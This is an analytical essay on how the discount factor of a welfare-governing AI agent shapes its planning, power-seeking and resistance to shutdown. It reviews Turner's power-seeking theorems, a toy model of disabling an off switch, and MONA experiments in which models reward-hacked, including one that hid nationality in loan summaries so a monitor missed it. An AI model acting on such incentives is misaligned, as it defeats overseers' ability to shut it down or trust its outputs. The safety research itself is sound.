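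Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid the problem by applying a single γ to everyone, but their agent may block exchanges that everyone wants. Suppose the patient citizen gives up 1 unit of welfare now in return for 1.03 next year. The impatient citizen receives 0.99 now, because arranging the exchange uses up 0.01, and gives up 1.03 next year. Both citizens gain when each one's welfare is discounted by their own factor. With a single γ, next year's gain and loss cancel out and only the loss of 0.01 remains, so an agent that maximises average welfare blocks the exchange.

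Whether this is a fault depends on whose judgment γ represents. Pitis observes that the impossibility would disappear if there were an objectively correct time preference to apply to everyone. A designer who sets γ on ethical grounds, or uses it only to account for an unavoidable risk of extinction, can apply the same factor to everyone and does not need to combine citizens' differing time preferences. The problem arises for a designer who justifies γ by human preferences, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer do, because those preferences differ.

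### Declining rates

The economist Martin Weitzman used the same arithmetic in 1998 for a single planner who does not know which discount rate is right. If γ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99, the planner should average the two weights on each future year, not the two values of γ. The expected weight on welfare in 50 years is about 0.305, whereas using the average γ of 0.945 would give 0.059. The further away the year, the closer the one-year factor comes to the highest γ the planner considers possible.

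Weitzman later asked more than 2,000 economists for the rate they would use to assess climate policies. He used their answers to derive a schedule that fell from 4 per cent a year for the immediate future to about zero beyond 300 years. These rates were for money, so a designer can't use them for γ, but the reasoning also applies to welfare. A designer unsure whether to use Stern's rate or Nordhaus's therefore has a reason to follow Stern for the distant future.

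Declining discount rates do not necessarily make plans inconsistent. If the agent later learns which rate is right, it may change its plan, but only because it has new information. Evidence may never settle an ethical disagreement about γ, however. In that case, the agent has to fix the schedule to calendar dates to stay consistent. If it restarts the schedule every year, it will always apply the steepest discounting to the years just ahead and reverse its plans, as it did with the 100 and the 103.

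A designer can keep the discount schedule fixed by including the date in each state's description and letting the discount factor depend on that date, which Pitis's 2019 axioms allow. An agent that starts in 2026 with equal confidence in annual discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 will then use a factor of 0.945 in its first year and about 0.989 in 2076. This increase is intended, so engineers who inspect the agent in 2076 should not treat it as a fault and reset the factor.

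## Checking how patience affects power-seeking and resistance to shutdown

The ethical arguments for treating later people fairly and the examples of the drained aquifer and the distant collapse all favour a discount factor γ close to 1. But a patient agent also has more reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Both usually have an immediate downside and bring benefits over many later steps, and a higher γ gives those steps more weight.

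### The price of an extra option

Suppose an agent that governs a region could take control of the neighbouring towns' reservoirs. The dispute would lower welfare by 5 this year, and the extra water would let the agent raise welfare by 0.2 in every later year. With a yearly discount factor of γ, those later gains are worth 0.2 × γ/(1−γ) today. The agent takes the reservoirs if this exceeds 5, which happens when γ is above about 0.962. The gains are worth 3.8 at a γ of 0.95 and about 6.5 at 0.97.

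Water, money and legal authority are useful for many purposes, so agents with very different aims might all find them worth paying for. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned it into mathematics by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

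where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V*(s) is the highest discounted total that any policy could achieve from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent can no longer affect where it already is.

The factor (1−γ)/γ normalises the result. From the next step onwards, the discount weights add up to γ/(1−γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9, 99 when γ is 0.99, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Without normalisation, even an agent that has shut down for good would appear to gain power as γ rises. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent receives 1/2 per step on average. Its discounted total, including the current step, rises from 5 at a γ of 0.9 to 50 at a γ of 0.99, but its normalised power is 1/2 at every γ. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has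 a normalised power of 2/3 at every γ, because it receives the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

Normalised power therefore doesn't measure how much reward an agent would give up to gain that power. To calculate that, one has to undo the normalisation. The second option adds 1/6 per step, so on average an agent would accept a one-time loss of up to γ/(1−γ) × 1/6 to get it. That limit is 1.5 for a γ of 0.9 and 16.5 for a γ of 0.99, so the patient agent would give up eleven times as much for the same gain in power.

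Patience can even reduce normalised power. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but it has to come back after each visit. Its power falls from nearly 0.67 when γ is close to 0 to about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. An impatient agent's power depends mostly on the next step, when it can choose freely, while a patient agent's power also depends on the later steps when it has to return.

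### What the theorems prove about γ

Turner and colleagues prove results about "most" reward functions. To define "most", they consider every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments support the claim as contradict it.

Some of their results hold for every γ. If, after relabelling some states, the agent can do everything from state A that it can do from state B, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions. The proof pairs each reward function that gives B more power with one that gives A more, obtained by swapping the rewards of the matching states. Under some further conditions, the action that keeps more options open is also optimal for most reward functions.

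The theorem requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller set, including its timing. If the larger set takes one step longer to reach, it may no longer contain that copy, in which case the theorem does not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have symmetries this strict.

Turner and colleagues' broader result about shutdown avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how long anything takes. It concerns agents that maximise the long-run average reward, which they treat as the case where γ equals 1. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the states it ends up in. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so if it could settle in several other states instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends at once if a ghost catches the player, while a surviving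 player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many that are unrelated to the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues prove less for a γ slightly below 1. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly increases power at 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether that action is then optimal for most reward functions, and only conjecture that agents with a γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems don't identify a value of γ below which resistance to shutdown disappears, or show that resistance grows steadily as γ rises.

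The action that brings more power can be suboptimal. In one example, going north gives access to three final states, while going north-east gives quicker access to two of them. With random rewards, going north brings more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only one third of the time. In the other cases, the best final state is one of the two that the agent can reach faster by going north-east.

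### Most reward functions and trained systems

All these results describe optimal policies in finite models where the agent can see the state of the world. Turner and colleagues concede that real agents rarely behave optimally, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about real systems by counting reward functions, even if those systems do behave optimally.

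Developers do not choose a reward function by shuffling rewards among states. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make robbery the better choice, but this doesn't mean that he only narrowly avoided becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that far more reassignments favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. The same applies to an agent whose training has led it to accept shutdown. The likelihood that an agent will resist shutdown depends on which values the training process tends to produce, and Turner and colleagues' model contains no training process.

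This is a serious objection to using the theorems as a forecast, especially for discounted social welfare, which is one specific reward function. A designer who has written that function down can work out whether it gives an agent reasons to resist shutdown, and gains little from knowing what most other functions would do.

Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that capable systems will probably learn acceptable values. As part of his evidence, he told the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. Its reply was that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up its research. A sensible answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act with real control. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards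 that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Another of Thorstad's examples shows how much counting states depends on how a modeller divides up the world. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it. Either developers can remove the danger this way, or an intelligent agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as it treats shutdown. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do about shutdown as well as Dreamland.

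He also points out that wanting power differs from being willing to harm people to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he cares about other things too. An agent can seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense and still want to benefit humanity, and resisting shutdown is much less extreme than disempowering everyone. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

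How much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown can depend heavily on γ. Thorstad's simplified account could mislead a designer about this, because he presents shutdown as the least favoured choice at any γ, which suggests that lowering γ would make no difference. Turner and colleagues prove their general result about shutdown only for the long-run average.

### A toy model of shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates this cost for a very simple agent. The agent earns a reward of r at each step while it runs. After each step there is a probability p that people shut it down permanently, and it then earns nothing more. If it cooperates, its chance of surviving each step, 1−p, works like a second discount factor, as the chance of avoiding extinction did for a society. Its expected total is

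r / (1 − γ(1−p))

Alternatively, it can spend one step disabling the off switch. This always works, costs C and earns no reward during that step, but afterwards the agent is safe for ever. Its total is then

γr/(1−γ) − C

Both formulas follow correctly from the assumptions. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, they give these values in units of r:

| γ | Cooperating | Resisting, before costs | Highest cost worth paying | The same, if the agent also earns r while resisting |
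|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.00 | None (−0.17) | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 16.81 | 19.00 | 2.19 | 3.19 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99.00 | 48.75 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 90.99 | 999.00 | 908.01 | 909.01 |

With a γ of 0.99, the agent resists if the penalty for doing so is less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With a γ of 0.9, it would not resist even if there were no penalty beyond the one step lost by resisting, because that step matters more to it than a small risk spread over the future. Without a further penalty, the agent resists only when γ is above 1/(1+√p), which is about 0.909 here.

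The last column shows how much the result for impatient agents depends on the lost step. If disabling the switch doesn't interrupt its work, even an agent with a γ of 0.9 will do it when that means giving up less than 0.83 in reward. Saklakov writes that a very short-sighted agent, with a γ of 0.5, essentially never resists, even when people have a 50 per cent chance of shutting it down at each step. Without the lost step, that agent would give up as much as 0.67 in reward to disable the switch, so a low γ weakens the incentive to resist but does not remove it.

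A greater risk of shutdown has the opposite effect. When γ is 0.9, raising the risk from 1 to 10 per cent per step raises the highest acceptable cost from −0.17 to 3.74. Operators who become suspicious and more likely to shut the agent down therefore give it more reason to disable the off switch. Saklakov holds p fixed in the calculations but notes that an agent expecting an imminent shutdown would have a stronger incentive to resist.

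The most generous assumption in this toy model is that resistance always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown. Even with no other penalty for trying, an agent with a γ of 0.95 would then resist only if its chance of success were above 88 per cent. The threshold falls to about 51 per cent with a γ of 0.99 and about 9 per cent with a γ of 0.999. The most patient agent accepts such a low chance because successful resistance would bring it far more reward than it expects from cooperating.

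Saklakov also draws conclusions that the model doesn't support. One is that an agent without built-in respect for human control will resist shutdown for "almost all" reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove this only for "most", which can mean as few as half of the reassignments. Under Saklakov's own formula, an agent below the switch point also prefers to cooperate. Another conclusion is that aligned agents never resist, but this follows only because the model represents alignment as a prohibitively high value of C.

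An agent that maximises discounted social welfare doesn't quite fit the model, because society goes on after the agent is shut down. Suppose that welfare would be 6 a year under the agent and 5.9 under the officials who would replace it. Shutdown would then reduce welfare by only 0.1 a year. With a γ of 0.99, a yearly risk of 1 per cent and no lost step, resistance is worth at most 49.75 × 0.1, or about 5 units of welfare. If the agent wrongly treated shutdown as the end of all welfare, resistance would seem worth up to almost 300 units. If it believed that the officials would govern better, it would have a reason to let them take over.

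The risk is that the agent overestimates how well it governs, and patience magnifies the consequences. For each 0.1 by which it overestimates its advantage, the agent will give up about 5 extra units of welfare to stay in control when γ is 0.99, sixty times the roughly 0.08 it will give up when γ is 0.9.

### Training an agent one step at a time

Lowering γ reduces an agent's incentive to resist shutdown, but it also makes the agent give less weight to people's long-term welfare. With a yearly γ of 0.9, the agent gains little from resisting shutdown, but it drains the aquifer. Raising γ to 0.97 is enough to make it ration the water. In Saklakov's model, with a yearly shutdown risk of 1 per cent, an agent with this higher γ would give up about seven years' reward to disable its off switch.

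Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA*, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to get the safety of a short horizon without this loss. They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by following a plan that takes several steps and that its designers would not want, such as taking control of the sensors that measure its performance.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that lead to high rewards later. MONA trains it to maximise only the reward for its present action, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. So that the agent can still do long tasks, an overseer adds a second reward, called approval, for actions that seem likely to help later. The overseer judges this without seeing how the action turns out. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to prepare a trick that would earn reward only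 later, unless the preparation looks good to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods used the same kinds of reward and differed only in how many earlier steps got credit for a later reward.

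In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its decisions hardly changed when the researchers changed the nationality on an application.

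The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so it could collect the reward twice. A one-step agent with accurate approval pushed in a single box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but they still found one at which it did so without blocking the camera.

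These results are encouraging, but the experiments were small. The two language tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three settings to contain a multi-step trick. They also tested approval that depends on results. In the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the researchers used its score as the approval for the summary. The model being trained soon began to hide nationality in its summaries again.

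MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. And a system may pursue long-term plans that it picked up elsewhere, since MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would add. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe it as one safeguard among several. They do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

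Its drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A program that relied on human approval for its foresight would probably never have learned to play it.

A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole future. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a fixed cut-off, after which rewards have no direct influence on training. With a γ of 0.9, about 35 per cent of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon of 10 steps. A cut-off at 10 steps removes that weight and can still count the nearer rewards in full. Neither discounting nor a cut-off guarantees that a shorter horizon is safer or that a longer one performs better. In one of their examples,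 an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it pursues a reward that comes just before a large loss.

### The agent's horizon and the overseers' patience

MONA shows that how far ahead an agent plans can differ from how much weight its overseers give to the future. In the town with the worn water main, an agent that considers only this year's welfare prefers neglect, by 8 to 3. Suppose overseers add their own estimate of welfare over the following two years, discounted with a γ of 0.9. This adds 13.68 for the repair and 7.34 for neglect. The agent still maximises a one-step reward, with its own γ at 0, but it now repairs the main. If the overseers used a γ of 0.5, it would neglect the main, as would an agent planning with that γ.

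Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the approval equals the exact value of everything that would follow under the best possible policy, a one-step agent makes the same choices as an agent that plans for the whole future. But if the reward has a loophole, the best policy exploits it, and a one-step agent trained on this approval would learn to exploit it too. MONA is safer only because the approval reflects what overseers understand and want, which includes the agent leaving the off switch alone.

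The separation therefore works only as far ahead as the overseers can forecast. To protect an aquifer that will run dry in twenty years, they have to predict its decline and reward rationing today. If they only rate how satisfied they are with this year's water supply, the agent will pump, however much they value future generations. Their forecasts may also be wrong, and an agent trained this way has no incentive to learn a better plan if they don't recognise that it is better.

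Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition uses the same γ for the agent's objective and for the standard by which people judge it. If a designer lowers that γ to make resistance to shutdown less attractive, an agent that drains the aquifer may count as aligned. The designer can avoid this by keeping a high γ in the standard and limiting the agent's planning horizon separately during training. The agent will then sometimes fall short of the standard, but people can see that it does.

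## Matching the discount factor to the accuracy of the world model

Even without any concern about shutdown, an agent may need to plan over a shorter period than its overseers care about because it can't predict well enough. With a yearly γ of 0.99, about 90 per cent of the weight in discounted social welfare lies more than ten years ahead, so an agent that maximises it relies mostly on its world model's predictions for those years. Berdoz and Wattenhofer worked out how accurate the model has to be, and their answer depends very strongly on γ.

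### Probably approximately aligned policies

An agent with an imperfect model can't be sure of finding the best policy, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a weaker standard. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, from any starting state, its discounted social welfare is within ε of the best possible with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The allowed failure probability δ covers only the random sampling in the agent's calculations, because discounted social welfare already averages over chance in the world.

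If a designer tolerates a loss of 10 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest possible totals, that tolerance allows a permanent collapse after 22 perfect years when γ is 0.9.

The existence theorem gives a condition under which such a policy exists. For every state and action, the divergence D between the true probabilities of the next state and the modelled ones must satisfy

D < ε²(1−γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

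where ΔW is the range of possible totals. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when they are identical, and infinite if the model rules out something that can actually happen.

### The planning algorithm

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove the theorem by constructing a policy that meets the definition. They adapt an older algorithm by Michael Kearns and two co-authors, which assumed that the agent knew the true probabilities. At each real step, the agent does the following for every available action:

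1. It uses the world model to draw a number of possible next states.
2. It asks a random sample of people how satisfied they would be in each of those states, combines their answers with the power mean and averages the results. This estimates the welfare of the next step.
3. It draws another set of possible next states and repeats the whole calculation from each of them, looking one step less far ahead. It averages the value of the best action found in each state and multiplies the average by γ.
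4. It adds the two estimates together.

The repetition stops at a fixed depth H, beyond which the agent counts everything as zero. The agent then takes the action with the highest total, observes the resulting state and starts again.

Asking only a sample of people works best for the utilitarian average. Under the worst-off rule, the sample may miss the person whose utility decides the result, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer exclude that rule from the theorem.

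### How errors accumulate

Small errors in the modelled probabilities matter because they enter the calculation repeatedly. When the agent values a possible next state, it includes all the welfare that might follow. An error in the probability of reaching that state can therefore distort the estimate by an amount proportional to ΔU/(1−γ), where ΔU is the difference between the highest and lowest utility. The same kind of error occurs at every level of the calculation, and adding up the levels contributes another factor of up to 1/(1−γ). Finally, the agent relies on equally faulty estimates at every later decision, which contributes a third. The loss from the model alone is then at most

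√(8D) × ΔU / (1−γ)³

The range ΔW is ΔU/(1−γ), so the loss is at most a fraction √(8D)/(1−γ)² of that range. Setting this fraction to 10 per cent gives a limit on D of 0.01(1−γ)⁴/8, which agrees with the theorem.

The same proof gives the depth H. It divides the tolerance left over after the model's errors equally among four other sources of error: sampling people, sampling states in the first step, sampling states in the third, and stopping at depth H. With a perfect model and a tolerance of 10 per cent, H must be large enough that γ^H is at most 0.0125(1−γ). The last row of the table also assumes two available actions and a δ of 5 per cent.

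| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the divergence D | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Same limit as an error in a 50% chance | 0.025 points | 0.006 points | 0.00025 points |
| Depth H with a perfect model | 64 steps | 144 steps | 895 steps |
| Branches in the calculation | about 10⁷⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁸⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁴⁷⁰⁰ |

In the town with the worn water main, a failing main has a 50 per cent chance of bursting each year. With a γ of 0.9, the model's estimate of that chance can be 50.02 per cent but not 50.03. Engineers would have to observe about 4 million failing mains to estimate it with a standard error of 0.025 percentage points. A γ of 0.99 requires a standard error a hundred times smaller, so they would have to observe about 40 billion. The model has to be this accurate for every action in every state.

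Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 10,000 times stricter if the tolerated loss is a fixed share of the range. If the tolerated loss is instead a fixed number of units of welfare, the limit becomes a million times stricter, because the range grows tenfold.

The number of branches grows exponentially with depth. Even if the agent drew only one future for each of its two actions, a depth of 64 would give 2⁶³ branches, or about 9 billion billion. The theorem requires far more draws. With a γ of 0.9, each estimate of the next step's welfare uses about 740 million possible states, and each estimate of what follows uses about 60 billion. In a country of 10 million that uses the utilitarian average, 99.3 per cent of the population would also have to rate the imagined states.

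These depths are for a perfect model. A model with a quarter of the permitted divergence uses half the tolerance, which raises the depths for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 to 71 and 964. As the divergence approaches the limit, the required depth and number of draws grow without bound.

### Sufficient conditions

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call their policy "computable" only in the sense that the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of possible states. They say they aren't yet concerned with efficiency. They describe their results as poor when γ is close to 1 and think this will be hard to improve, because it reflects the difficulty of foreseeing the future. A better algorithm might reduce the sampling, but it would still need an accurate model, and nobody can measure a model's accuracy exactly without knowing the true probabilities. Because of these difficulties, they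 turn to safe policies instead.

All of these figures are sufficient conditions, and the proof does not show that an agent fails when they don't hold. The proof allows for every error pushing in the worst direction at every step, but in real decisions an agent can often choose correctly despite larger errors. In the three-year comparison for the water main with a γ of 0.9, the agent correctly repairs the main as long as its model puts the yearly chance of a burst above about 38 per cent. With a γ of 0.99, that threshold falls to about 32 per cent. In this case a more patient agent can tolerate a worse model, although the theorem's limits might suggest the opposite.

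The theorem is therefore a poor reason to rule out a γ of 0.99. It does show that nobody can currently guarantee near-optimal government at that γ with this approach, which gives a designer who wants a guarantee a strong incentive to lower γ. But the guarantee then applies to a different objective. An agent that is perfectly aligned at a γ of 0.9 pumps the region's groundwater dry. If utilities run from 0 to 10, that choice loses a quarter of the range when judged at a γ of 0.99, so the agent isn't even approximately aligned there at a tolerance of 10 per cent.

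### Planning with a lower factor

A designer can use two discount factors to respond to a poor model without changing the objective. People judge results with the evaluation factor, γ_eval, while the agent plans with the planning factor, γ_plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that an agent with a model estimated from limited data can get better results, as judged by γ_eval, when γ_plan is lower than γ_eval.

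For example, a region can spend its budget on a clinic, which brings 5 units of welfare this year, or on one of twenty long-term programmes. None of the programmes has any effect, but the data are so limited that the model's estimates of their yearly effects are off by up to 0.1 in either direction. An agent planning with a γ of 0.99 can value the most overestimated programme at up to 0.1 × 100 = 10 and choose it over the clinic. With a γ of 0.9, the agent values the same programme at 1 at most, so it builds the clinic. The clinic is the better choice even for people who discount future welfare with a γ of 0.99.

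Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. With a γ of 0, the agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so errors in its predictions about later states can't mislead it. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on what the model predicts. In a problem with ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and at a high enough γ at least 256 of them could be optimal. The agent then has more ways to choose a policy that looks best only because of errors in its data.

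They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with an evaluation factor of 0.99. For each problem, they built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short records of random behaviour, planned with different discount factors and scored the plans in the true problem. The best planning factor could be well below 0.99, and it tended to rise with more data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same pattern, and *POMRL* (2022) found that prior knowledge of the true probabilities also lengthens the best planning horizon.

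When a world model is reliable in some situations but not in others, a single discount factor for planning is a crude remedy for its errors. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and plans further ahead where they build up slowly. In experiments, the agent learned significantly faster than agents using comparable methods.

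### What a lower planning factor can cost

If one of the twenty programmes really did bring 0.1 units a year for ever, the agent with a planning factor of 0.9 would miss it. A lower factor shrinks real long-term benefits along with imaginary ones. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the total loss that includes both effects:

R_max × [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ_plan)] + 2R_max/(1−γ_plan)² × √(L/2n)

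R_max is the highest possible reward per step, n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and L is a term that grows slowly with the size of the problem. The first part, the loss from looking less far ahead, equals the difference between the two effective horizons. The second part, the loss from the inaccurate model, shrinks with more data and grows quickly with γ_plan. For fixed L, the horizon that minimises the bound is proportional to the square root of n, so planning ten times as far ahead takes a hundred times as much data.

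The bound offers little protection to a designer who needs a guarantee. With an evaluation factor of 0.99 and a planning factor of 0.9, its first term alone is 90 times R_max, while the largest possible loss is 100 times R_max. Limiting that term to 10 times R_max requires a planning factor of at least 0.989. Planning with a much lower factor often helps in experiments, but in the worst case it loses nearly all the achievable reward.

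*On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) derives a bound on the loss that is tighter than earlier ones when the model meets a certain condition on its quality. The bound accounts for how much the agent's actions affect what happens next, since a bad policy does little harm when those actions have little effect. But calculating it requires the true model, so it is mainly useful as a guide. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study the case where the model is accurate. A lower planning factor then saves computation but can't improve the plan.

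Engineers also lower γ because high values make their learning algorithms unstable. In one test in *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a widely used algorithm stopped learning properly when γ rose above 0.99, even though the task had a finite length. The paper proposes keeping γ low and learning a modified reward that steers the agent towards a high undiscounted total. At a γ of 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400, but the modified reward became harder to learn as γ fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) also found that higher discount factors helped with long-term planning but made learning less stable.

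### When a technical setting becomes a moral one

Some uses of discounting clearly have no moral content. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* discounts only a language model's reasoning, and does so to make the reasoning shorter, not because the end of a calculation matters less than the beginning. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by about 0.5 to 1 per cent, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

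The γ of a governing agent is much easier to misread. Suppose officials in the dry region want an evaluation factor of 0.99. The engineers find that the groundwater model is unreliable beyond about ten years, so they set the planning factor to 0.9 and write "gamma = 0.9" in a configuration file. Some years later, an auditor who knows that the definition of alignment contains a γ finds the file, checks the agent's decisions against 0.9 instead of 0.99, and passes the agent even though it has been draining the aquifer.

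With a discount factor of 0.99, welfare thirty years ahead has a weight of 0.74, and with a factor of 0.9 it has a weight of 0.04. The auditor has therefore judged the agent as if people's welfare in thirty years mattered about a seventeenth as much as the officials intended, although nobody decided that it should. The mistake can also persist after a better groundwater model becomes available. The engineers should then raise the planning factor, but if everyone regards 0.9 as the region's policy on future generations, they may think they have no authority to change it.

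Georgiev and colleagues object that engineers usually choose "an arbitrary discount factor that has little meaning in an engineering context". *AdaGamma* (2026) reviews both the use of lower factors to stabilize learning and the opposing view that discounting is a substantive choice about the problem. Both descriptions can be true of the same system if it uses one discount factor for learning and another to define its objective. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's algorithm plans with the same γ that defines alignment, so a designer has to add a second factor.

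### Recording the two factors

A designer can keep the factors apart with a short written record:

1. **Fix the evaluation factor first.** State its value, the length of a step, the half-life in years, the reasons for it and who approved it. Limited data, computing cost and unstable training are not acceptable reasons.
2. **Choose the planning factor by testing.** Try several values and score every resulting plan with the evaluation factor, using a model built from data that the agent has not seen. Record the value chosen, the version of the world model and the test results. Give the two factors different names in the code, so that neither is simply "gamma".
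3. **List the decisions on which they disagree.** Any choice with a switch point between the two factors needs a person to review it. The groundwater's switch point of 0.966 lies between 0.9 and 0.99, so the officials should decide about pumping themselves or impose a limit on it.
4. **Set separate rules for changing them.** Engineers should test the planning factor again whenever the world model changes. Only the people who approved the evaluation factor, or their successors, should be able to change it.

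The second step is the hardest to do well. With an evaluation factor of 0.99, ten years of records cover less than 10 per cent of the total weight, so the score depends mostly on a simulation of later years. If the test model has the same errors about those years as the agent's model, the planning factor that scores best will be too high. Testing against several models built on different assumptions reduces this risk, and the record should include how much the best planning factor varied between them.

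## Measuring the time preference of a trained language model

A written record of discount factors covers only the values that engineers set. An agent may also rely on a large language model to propose its actions, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter allows. Such a model contains no γ that an auditor could look up. If it has a stable time preference, researchers have to infer it from the model's choices.

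### Turning answers into a discount rate

Most researchers test models with questions written for people. The Kirby questionnaire is a common choice, with 27 questions that each offer a smaller sum today or a larger one later. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) gives $80 today or $85 in 157 days as a typical example. Researchers fit the hyperbolic formula to the answers, measuring delays in days. Someone indifferent between these two sums has a discount rate k of (85/80 − 1)/157, or about 0.0004 per day, and anyone with a higher k takes the $80.

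A language model will answer all 27 questions whether or not it has a consistent preference, so the fitted discount rate k means little without further checks. For example, a model that always picks the first option will look moderately patient if half the questions list the later payment first. Researchers therefore reword the questions, relabel the options and reverse their order.

*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) fitted discount rates to GPT's answers in several languages and found that GPT was more patient in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly. *LLM economicus?* (2024) asked models to choose between a sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. It concluded that their discounting was far more irrational than rational, but noted that there is no agreed rational rate.

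### Small models and the Kirby questionnaire

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, combined such questions with a study of a model's internals. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, but gave the Kirby questionnaire to two related models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B. They told each to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The fitted k was 0.0025 for the 4B model and 0.0016 for the 8B model, compared with about 0.013 for people. A Claude model and a Gemini model also had a k of 0.0016.

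By this measure, the models discount five to eight times less steeply than people. But a second method gave a very different result. For each question, Rios-Sialer and colleagues fixed the immediate sum and the delay, then varied the later sum until they found the amount at which the model switched its choice. They tested later sums of up to 20 times the immediate one. They repeated the search after asking the models to reason briefly in writing before answering.

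| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from the questionnaire | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 0.013 |
| Weight this gives money a year away | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Questions with a switching amount | 26 of 27 | 8 of 27 | |
| Median k at those amounts | 0.018 | 0.057 | |
| Questions with a switching amount, after written reasoning | 10 of 27 | 12 of 27 | |
| Median k at those amounts | 0.037 | 0.046 | |

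At the switching amounts, both models look more impatient than people, so the main finding that they are several times more patient depends on the particular sums in the questionnaire.

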